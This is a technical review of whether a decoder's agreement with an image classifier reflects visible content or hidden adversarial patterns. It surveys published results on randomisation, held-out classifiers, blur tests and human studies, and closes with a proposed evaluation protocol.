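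Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether such averaging leads to recognisable images. They averaged a ResNet-50's output over noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 128 brightness steps. They then adjusted photographs to raise the averaged score for a chosen class. The results resembled that class, while an ordinary network gave grainy versions of the original photographs. Noise of 1.0 tended to produce one coherent object, while noise of 0.25 produced features of the class scattered over the image.

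However, the averaged network had also been trained on noisy images, and the ordinary one had not. Kaur and colleagues did not average an ordinary network's output, so the training may account for most of the difference. They usually drew 20 noise samples per step, but a single sample gave only slightly less developed images. The noise changes at each of the 300 steps, so the search averages over it even with one sample per step, and this result therefore doesn't show that averaging matters little. There is also theoretical support for the role of training. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a gradient-alignment objective from the loss for training on noisy images, and links this objective to the meaningful gradients of classifiers trained that way.

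Averaging over noise does come with a mathematical guarantee for any network. If h is the averaged probability of a class, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function, then raising h from h₁ to h₂ takes a change to the image of size at least

σ · (Φ⁻¹(h₂) − Φ⁻¹(h₁))

With σ at 0.5, going from 0.08 to 0.92 takes a change of size 1.4, or about 0.9 brightness steps per value when spread over a 224 by 224 colour image. The guarantee therefore still allows invisible patterns. Stronger noise raises the minimum change, but Vaeth and colleagues observed that ordinary classifiers fail on very noisy images, so the consistency term would then compare two poor predictions.

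### Results from image generation

Most practical experience comes from methods that adjust one image at a time. In feature visualisation, researchers search for an image that strongly activates some part of a network. The suggestion to shift the image at random during the search goes back to *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). *Feature Visualization* (2017), which applies the method to GoogLeNet, also rotates and rescales the image at random. The changes can be mild. One code example shifts the image by about a pixel, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and rescales it by up to 10%.

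Randomisation can also replace penalties that need careful tuning. *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) used the same random changes and settings to generate images from many types of classifier, including vision transformers. Earlier methods relied on smoothness penalties that researchers had to adjust for each network.

The clearest before-and-after example uses CLIP, a pair of networks that score how well an image fits a caption. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) searched the latent space of the generator BigGAN for images with a high score, starting from a picture of a dog and using the caption "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours, even though the search could only reach images that BigGAN can generate. When the search instead used the score averaged over random colour changes, shifts, resizing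 and cut-out patches, the dog quickly turned into a white cat. This also raised the plain score by a similar amount, whereas the first search had not raised the averaged score.

Even so, CLIP seems to score the resulting images too highly. It picked the correct caption out of 100 for up to 98.5% of FuseDream's images, but for only 82.8% of real photographs. A separate retrieval network did slightly worse on FuseDream's images than on the photographs, at 66.1% against 68.6%, though it should have done better if the images illustrated their captions more literally than photographs do.

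Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, switched the random changes on and off one by one while generating 3D objects from captions. Without any random changes, the results were noisy and did not fit the caption. Colour changes, shifts and cut-outs produced the right textures, but scattered like a cloud of points. Random backgrounds produced a compact object, and combining all of these changes gave a clear match to the caption. Adding random changes of perspective removed stray background textures for some objects but made others too smooth. Lee and Chang judged these results from example images and did not report a score for each setting.

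They measured how much the finished objects depended on the CLIP model used to make them. For 153 captions, that model picked the right caption for 98.7% of the best method's objects, while a second CLIP model did so for 88.2%. With an earlier method, Dream Fields, the figures were 93.5% and 59.8%. All these methods used randomisation, so randomisation did not remove the guiding model's advantage.

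Randomisation can also stall a search. In Lee and Chang's experiments, the scene stayed empty when they applied the random changes without adding a term that encouraged a solid object in the middle, because the gradients were close to zero. A decoder with a reconstruction loss is less likely to have this problem, since that loss provides its own gradient.

The most recent of these results is the clearest evidence that randomisation alone is not enough. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, also generated images by raising a CLIP score, with shifts of up to 56 pixels, noise of about 51 brightness steps and 32 random versions per step. They built each image as a sum of components with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 and adjusted all of them at once. In the paper's comparison, adjusting the pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern. Random changes and several CLIP models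 together added some structure, but the image became coherent only with the multi-resolution components. They state that neither the randomisation nor the components are enough alone.

The finest component can represent every pixel pattern, so the components do not rule out any image. They probably work by changing which solution the search reaches first. A single number in a coarse component affects many pixels, so a small step there has a large effect, and broad shapes appear before fine patterns can satisfy the score. A decoder's architecture can have a similar influence, but its strength will differ between decoders.

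Fort and Whitaker also reconstructed photographs from the 512 numbers that CLIP produces for each one. The reconstructions kept the main elements and style of the originals, but details varied between attempts. This method is close to decoding with feature matching, except that the search runs separately for each image and no decoder is trained.

### Comparing activations under random changes

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) report measurements for feature matching in *E-LPIPS*, where they attacked LPIPS, the perceptual distance based on deep activations. They measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy, then moved a second image as far as possible towards an unrelated picture without exceeding that LPIPS distance from the photograph. The table gives the second image's average pixel distance from the photograph, over 30 photographs, as a multiple of the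 noisy copy's. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Version of the distance | Pixel distance reached |
|---|---|
| Plain LPIPS | 16.3 |
| More layers compared, and average pooling | 14.5 |
| Random shifts, rotations and swapped axes | 10.8 |
| Random colour changes | 6.3 |
| Random downscaling | 4.6 |
| Dropout, which switches off 1% of activations at random | 3.0 |

The attacker had full knowledge of the random changes and optimised through them, which is a much stricter test than applying the changes to a finished pattern. Kettunen and colleagues note that similar randomisation had failed to protect classifiers. They attribute the difference to an attacker having to control all the inner activations to fool the distance, but only the output layer to fool a classifier. If they are right, randomisation should help a decoder trained with feature matching more than one trained with a consistency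 term.

They also used the distance as a training loss for networks that remove noise from photographs or enlarge them fourfold. The randomised version gave slightly but consistently better results. With some architectures, the plain version sometimes produced strange results, but the randomised one never did. One random draw per training step was generally enough, and training took no longer.

### A generator trained with and without noise

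The closest experiment to the missing decoder one used CycleGAN, which learned to hide photographic details in maps. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, trained one network to turn video game frames into maps with one colour per type of object, and a second to turn the maps back into frames. In one case, the map labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet the second network restored the car perfectly. Bashkirova and colleagues then added random noise to the maps during training before passing them to the second network.

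To measure the hidden signal, they replaced each colour in the map with the nearest colour in the official palette, which erases faint patterns, and recorded how much worse the restored photograph became. They also measured how much the restored photograph changed when they added noise. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Data | Noise in training | Loss from erasing faint patterns | Sensitivity to noise |
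|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | No | 27.4 | 446.9 |
| Video game | Yes | 9.2 | 94.2 |
| Aerial photographs | No | 21.8 | 251.2 |
| Aerial photographs | Yes | 12.3 | 222.2 |

The maps also became slightly more accurate. For the video game, the researchers lowered the weights of the consistency losses when they added the noise, so the noise may not explain the whole improvement. They kept the weights the same for the aerial photographs, where the hidden signal shrank by less than half.

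A decoder with a frozen classifier would probably benefit less. CycleGAN had to hide the details of a whole photograph, and its second network could learn to stop relying on a signal that the noise made unreliable. A decoder only has to correct a few logits. Noise of about 7.5 brightness steps, like that used for the video game, would hardly disturb the adversarial pattern's effect in the 224 by 224 linear example.

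### Patterns that survive

Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial patterns can cause misclassification across a wide range of random changes to the image. The changes included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling between 0.9 and 1.4 times, shifts, changes in brightness and noise of up to about 25 brightness steps. They maximised the average log-probability of a wrong class over these changes, minus a penalty on the visible difference from the original. This is a decoder's objective with the sign reversed, applied to one image at a time.

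They made one altered version of each of 1,000 photographs and tested it under 1,000 new random transformations. Inception v3 chose the intended wrong class 96.4% of the time and a correct class 0.9% of the time. They also printed a three-dimensional turtle with an altered surface pattern. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different angles, and a turtle in two. A baseball altered to be classified as an espresso was given that label in 59 of 100 photographs.

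Some of the altered images looked the same as the originals, while others were visibly changed but still recognisable as the original object. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image, and that a wide enough range makes the attack impossible. However, transformations that extreme also destroy the real content. Randomisation thus makes an adversarial pattern harder to produce, and its value for a decoder depends on whether this difficulty grows faster than the difficulty of drawing the missing content.

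Networks can also learn to add such durable patterns to many images. *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) trained one network to hide a code in photographs and another to read it after random distortions. The nearly invisible patterns carried 56 bits through printing and re-photographing, and naming one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10. The reading network learned the code during training, which a frozen classifier can't do, but the Inception v3 results show that frozen classifiers already respond to some durable patterns.

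Randomisation can also make the surviving patterns work on more networks. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) optimises attacks over shifted copies of an image, approximating this by blurring the gradient. The best attack, which added another kind of input randomisation and was computed against four ordinary classifiers, fooled eight defended systems 82% of the time on average. If a decoder learned patterns like these, a second classifier might agree with the first even though the decoded image lacked the visible content.

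### Randomising the classifier

A researcher can also vary the classifier instead of the image. The term then compares each network's predictions for the two images and averages the results over several networks f₁, f₂ and so on. In the linear case, averaging K classifiers with unrelated weights makes w shorter by a factor of √K, so a pattern needs about 1.7 times the pixel change to satisfy the term with three classifiers. Averaging doesn't increase the pixel change needed along any direction that the classifiers share.

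Using several networks at once has given mixed results. When Lukas and colleagues matched several networks, success depended on which ones they combined. Lee and Chang found that the largest CLIP model produced incoherent objects when it guided the search alone, but combining it with a smaller one often gave finer detail than any single model. For one caption, a pizza, the combination was worse. Fort and Whitaker found that three CLIP models were only marginally better than one. Baluja and Fischer's attacks on three classifiers at once show that one pattern can satisfy several networks.

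Dropout largely avoids pulling the image towards content that only the extra classifiers use, because every random version is the same network with a few activations switched off. In the LPIPS attack, switching off just 1% of the activations reduced the distance reached from 4.6 to 3.0. That result is for feature matching, and it is unknown whether dropout would help as much with a consistency term.

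### Fine detail that the classifier does use

Randomising the classifier's input does not distinguish an adversarial pattern from a faint feature of the original that affected the prediction. Suppose the classifier mistook a cat for a dog because of a fine texture in its fur, and the random changes include enough downscaling to erase that texture. The classifier may then label both the original and the decoded image "cat" after they are transformed. In that case, the consistency term is low whether or not the decoder reproduced the texture, so it does not train the decoder to preserve it. Including the untransformed images among the random versions does train the decoder to preserve the texture, but it also rewards any adversarial pattern that has the same effect on the prediction.

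## How can one test whether agreement comes from visible content?

Several tests together can show fairly reliably whether agreement comes from visible content, but any one of them can mislead. The most useful test compares two decoders that differ only in the consistency term. If the term makes the classifier under study agree much more often, but other networks and people recognise no more than before, the extra agreement probably comes from adversarial patterns.

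A high agreement score is weak evidence that agreement comes from visible content if the decoder was trained to maximise agreement. ClaDec is the clearest example, because its images score highly even though they are unrecognisable. FeatInv's agreement rates are lower, but they are better evidence because its loss did not reward agreement.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) report this problem in *Looking in the Mirror*. Their system, Mirror-CFE, explains a classifier's decisions by decoding its activations into counterfactual images. The decoder's loss includes a KL consistency term, a reconstruction loss and a discriminator. When they also penalised pixel distance from the original photograph, the decoder produced images that looked like the original but that the classifier assigned to the target class. They attribute this to imperceptible noise. Changing the prediction while keeping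 the pixels close to the original is harder than reproducing a prediction, but an agreement score would still have counted those images as successes.

### Checking with a held-out classifier

Adversarial patterns often work best on the network they were made for, while visible content should affect any network trained for the same task. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, built the oracle score on this idea. For a set C of edited images, a classifier under study f and a held-out classifier o, the score is

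Oracle = (number of images c in C with f(c) = o(c)) / |C|

They compared three ways of making counterfactual images and counted only edits that had changed f's prediction.

| Method | Digits, pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 | Digits, pixels from 0 to 1 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, tiny changes | 73.4% | 48.3% | 82.8% |
| Gradient search guided by an autoencoder | 37.7% | 38.5% | 32.8% |
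| Generative model, larger and more realistic changes | 93.1% | 91.9% | 89.9% |

The realistic edits scored highest each time, but on faces the tiny changes were only seven points behind. The two digit columns describe the same edits, yet rescaling the pixels and training new networks for that scale alone moved one score by 25 points. A score from a single oracle is therefore unreliable. The generative method also explained a different kind of classifier than the other two methods did, so edit quality may not account for the whole gap.

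Väth and colleagues recommend a committee of held-out classifiers. They count how often each one assigns the target class, rather than using the oracle score, which counts agreement on any class. Their results suggest including a robust classifier. When only ConvNeXt's gradient guided the edits, Swin assigned the target class to about 20% of them and a robust ResNet-50 to about 1%. The robust network was probably harder to fool with faint patterns, but it was also much less accurate on ordinary photographs (57.9% against Swin's 87.3%), so it may have missed some real content.

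Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, use a copy instead of an independent classifier. They train a second network to imitate the classifier under study, starting from different random weights. Their non-adversarial rate is

NA = N_both / N_flipped

where N_flipped is the number of edits that change the classifier's prediction and N_both the number that also change the copy's. Unlike the flip rate quoted earlier for ACE, NA leaves out failed edits. The table gives the flip rate first and NA second, for ResNet-18 classifiers. DiME is another diffusion method, and SCE is the team's own.

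| What the classifier predicts | ACE | DiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99.0%, 98.0% | 100.0%, 91.0% | 81.0%, 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 51.0%, 80.4% | 92.0%, 64.1% | 91.0%, 97.8% |
| Smiling, with a misleading tag in the photographs | 34.0%, 55.9% | 88.5%, 12.4% | 94.0%, 100.0% |
| Brightness of a synthetic square | 3.4%, 100.0% | 31.9%, 28.4% | 100.0%, 96.1% |
| Benign or malignant tissue | 56.5%, 29.2% | 93.0%, 44.6% | 53.0%, 100.0% |

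NA and the share of predictions changed only make sense together. ACE has a perfect NA on the squares, but it changed the prediction for only 3.4% of them. With the misleading tag, DiME changed most predictions, but about seven in eight of those edits did not change the copy's prediction. SCE's high rates need some caution because SCE already follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, so testing it on a second copy is not a fully independent check.

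The tag shows why a copy can be preferable to an independent classifier. It resembles a copyright mark in the corner of the photograph and occurs more often with one of the two classes, so the classifier can learn to rely on it. An edit that adds or removes the tag is therefore a correct and visible explanation. A network trained on ordinary faces would not respond to that edit, but a copy probably would. However, a copy may also share more of the original's vulnerability to faint patterns.

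For networks that predict a number instead of a class, *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) uses the average absolute difference between the two networks' predictions.

It is fairer to test a decoder by comparing the held-out classifier's predictions for the original and the decoded image. In the example of the cat mistaken for a dog, an independent classifier would label even a perfect copy of the photograph "cat", so its failure to predict "dog" is no evidence against the decoder. The Label Variation Score of Hvilshøj and colleagues makes this comparison for separate attributes, such as lipstick or a smile, with one classifier for each. A decoder that passes has kept enough visible content, or at least enough usable information, for the held-out classifier. It may still have drawn a good cat and added a hidden pattern that makes the original classifier predict "dog".

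### The limits of transfer as evidence

A change that helps a second network can be invisible to people. Liao and colleagues trained their guided denoiser with a loss that used only Inception v3, yet it raised a ResNet's accuracy on strongly attacked photographs from 38.4% to 71.7%. People could recognise the objects before and after denoising, so the gain came from changes in fine noise rather than new visible content.

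Part of the gain comes from removing the attack, and a related result gives a rough idea of how much. Liao and colleagues also computed strong attacks against Inception v4, a network they had not used in training, and classified the attacked photographs with Inception v3. Accuracy was 41.0% without a denoiser, 55.7% with the one trained on pixel error and 72.2% with the one trained on logits. If the pixel-trained denoiser only removed noise, that removal accounts for about half of the logit-trained denoiser's improvement. The other half may come from helpful patterns or from removing the noise that matters most to a classifier. A decoder has no attack to remove, so only the helpful patterns are relevant.

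Some transfer is likely. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from one network's adversarial patterns were also the most easily fooled by that network's attacks. They conclude that networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that these features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. In its experiment, a classifier that could use only non-robust features in training did well above chance on test images where only robust features were useful. If that is right, there is no sharp line between visible content and adversarial patterns, and even a diverse committee will sometimes accept an image that people can't read.

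### Training a new classifier on the decoded images

Schneider and Vlachos reason that a faithful explanation of a good classifier should help another network learn the same task. So they train a new classifier on the decoded images and measure its accuracy. These are their results for Fashion-MNIST with the VGG classifier.

| Images used to train the new classifier | Its accuracy |
|---|---|
| Decoded from an untrained network | 85.0% |
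| ClaDec with reconstruction loss only (α = 0) | 88.2% |
| ClaDec with both losses (α = 0.9) | 90.1% |
| ClaDec with classification loss only (α = 1), unrecognisable | 90.3% |

In the second row, the unrecognisable images scored two points higher than the recognisable ones. They also scored higher with a ResNet, at 91.2% against 89.8%. Schneider and Vlachos interpret the higher accuracy as a sign that the images are more truthful to the classifier, but a simpler explanation is that a new classifier can learn to classify images by any regular mark. Suppose a decoder ignored the photograph and printed one of ten barcodes, depending on the class the original classifier predicted. The new classifier would learn the barcodes and become about as accurate as the original, which was right roughly 90% of the time.

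The test has another weakness, shown in the first row of the table. The untrained network was 10% accurate, no better than guessing, but its activations preserved enough of each picture for the new classifier to reach 85%. The test therefore measures how much class information the images contain in any form, and rules out only images that contain very little.

A stricter version of the test trains the new classifier on decoded images and tests it on natural photographs. Barcodes would fail because natural photographs do not contain them. Patterns that exploit a quirk of one network, called "adversarial bugs" in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), would also fail. Non-robust features would pass, as Ilyas and colleagues showed in their mislabelled-image experiment and the 2026 paper confirms. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeats that experiment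 with universal patterns, which each work on many images. The new network also learned from these, though less than from patterns computed for individual images.

### Blur, compression, rounding and noise

One can also alter the decoded image before classifying it, hoping to destroy faint patterns but spare visible content. Chowdhury and colleagues apply Gaussian blur to counterfactual images and count how many the classifier still assigns to the target class.

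| Method | Digits: before, after blur | Clothing: before, after | Blood cells: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial attack | 100%, 74% | 100%, 88% | 99%, 99% |
| ExpGAN, a generator | 100%, 61% | 99%, 82% | 60%, 50% |
| Mirror-CFE, first edit that changes the prediction | 100%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 99%, 99% |

The blur test got the comparison between the first two rows wrong. On all three datasets, ExpGAN's edits survived blur less often than the attack's did, even though ExpGAN's edits looked like the target class. Nearly all of Mirror-CFE's edits survived, although its developers describe two of the three clothing examples they printed, and the blood-cell example, as adversarial.

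Blur can also create agreement. The classifier assigned the target class to 14% of the blood-cell edits made with CEM, an older method, before blur and to 44% afterwards. The test should therefore also include blurring untouched photographs and checking how often the classifier's predictions change.

Blur misses some patterns because it removes only fine detail. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves 0.7% of a wave that repeats every two pixels, but 73% of one that repeats every eight pixels and 93% of one that repeats every 16. JPEG compression also discards mainly fine detail, so it misses coarser patterns too. Rounding and added noise are weaker still, since the patterns in the linear example survived both.

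These tests are more informative when agreement disappears than when it survives. If a blur too mild to change the predictions for ordinary photographs removes the agreement, the classifier was relying on fine detail in the decoded image. That detail could still be real, such as the texture of fur. If the decoder was trained with random blur or noise, agreement that survives the same treatment is very weak evidence that it comes from visible content.

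### Comparing with a decoder trained without the term

Subtracting one image from another and amplifying the difference can make a faint pattern visible. Liao and colleagues subtracted the clean photograph, and their amplified images show that the logit-trained denoiser added noise. This works poorly for a decoder, because most of the difference between its output and the photograph is blur and missing detail.

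A better method is to subtract the output of a twin, a decoder with the same architecture, starting weights and training data but no consistency term. The difference is mostly the effect of that term. Amplifying it 20 times turns a pattern of 1.2 brightness steps into one of 24, which is easy to see. Because two training runs never match exactly, a second twin with different starting weights helps show how much of the difference is due to chance.

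To find out whether the difference affects the classifier, the researcher has to add parts of it back to the twin's image and run the classifier on the result. Looking at the difference isn't enough, because a fine grid may be a harmless by-product of how the decoder enlarges its images. A frequency plot isn't enough either, because a peak at fine scales could come from an adversarial pattern or from restored fabric texture, and a faint, broad shading would not appear at fine scales.

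### Asking people

Testing whether people can see the content ultimately requires human participants. To test a consistency term, researchers could reuse the guessing task from the Perception Visualization study, showing one group the decoder's images and another group the twin's. Misclassified photographs are the most useful because participants cannot answer correctly by naming the object in the photograph.

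The study needs a fair number of images. If each group makes one guess for each of 200 photographs and is right about half the time, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a gain of less than ten points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

If people guess the classifier's prediction more accurately when the decoder is trained with the consistency term, the term has added something visible. As with the glasses in StylEx's user study, this doesn't show that the classifier responds to what was added. It also doesn't show that the added content was in the photograph. A decoder that drew a typical dog whenever the activations indicated "dog" would help people guess the prediction, but it would mislead them about what caused it.

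### A proposed protocol for one decoder

The protocol below is a new proposal, and nobody has yet tried it as a whole. Suppose a decoder reconstructs 224 by 224 colour photographs from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, and a twin decoder is trained without the consistency term. On 1,000 test photographs, the classifier's top class matches the original's for 900 of the decoder's images and 600 of the twin's. For simplicity, suppose the 900 include all the 600. The term then accounts for the other 300, where it may have restored missing content, added a faint pattern or invented visible content typical of the class.

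1. **Make controls with a known answer.** Start from the twin's 300 images. For one control set, blend in the real photograph until the classifier returns the original class. For the other, run a standard adversarial attack until it does. Apply every later step to both sets, and disregard any step that fails to separate them.
2. **Measure pixel error.** Compare the decoder's images and the twin's with the original photographs.
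3. **Use held-out classifiers.** Include a robust network, two ordinary ones with other architectures and a copy of the classifier under study. Compare each one's predictions for the photograph and the decoded image.
4. **Split the difference by size.** Subtract the twin's image from the decoder's. Cap the change in each pixel value at two brightness steps, add these capped changes to the twin's image and classify it. Then do the same with the remainder. The cap would keep all of a typical 1.2-step pattern, but under 3% of a lesion that is 0.3 darker than its surroundings.
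5. **Ask people to guess the prediction**, with separate groups for the decoder and the twin.
6. **Show people the photograph** next to the decoded image, and ask whether the feature that suggested the class is in both.

| Measurement | Restored content | Faint pattern | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error, compared with the twin | Falls | Barely changes or rises slightly | Rises |
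| Held-out classifiers' match with the photograph | Improves for most | Improves little, mainly for the copy | Worsens where the classifier under study was wrong |
| Twin's image plus capped changes | Original class seldom returns | Usually returns | Seldom returns |
| Twin's image plus the remainder | Usually returns | Seldom returns | Usually returns |
| People's guesses | Improve | Stay the same | Improve |
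| Feature also in the photograph | Yes | No feature to find | No |

Researchers can also try the protocol on a classifier whose cue they have planted themselves, such as Bender and colleagues' tag. In FakeMNIST, which Hvilshøj and colleagues use, coloured pixels in the top-left corner determine the label and the digit is irrelevant. If the decoded images lack these pixels but the classifier still agrees, the decoder has failed, and the protocol should detect the failure.

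Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose the faint, capped changes alone restore the original class for 210 of the 300 photographs and the larger, remaining changes alone restore it for 120, with 60 photographs counted in both groups. Then 150 photographs need only the faint changes, 60 need only the larger ones, and 30 need both together. For the 60 where either is enough, the split does not show which one the classifier relies on in the full image.

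The figure of 150 is good evidence of adversarial patterns only if capped changes rarely restore the class in the control set made from real photographs. If they restored it for 90 of those 300 images, small amounts of real content would often be enough to change the prediction. The researcher should then lower the cap to one step and repeat the test on both control sets.
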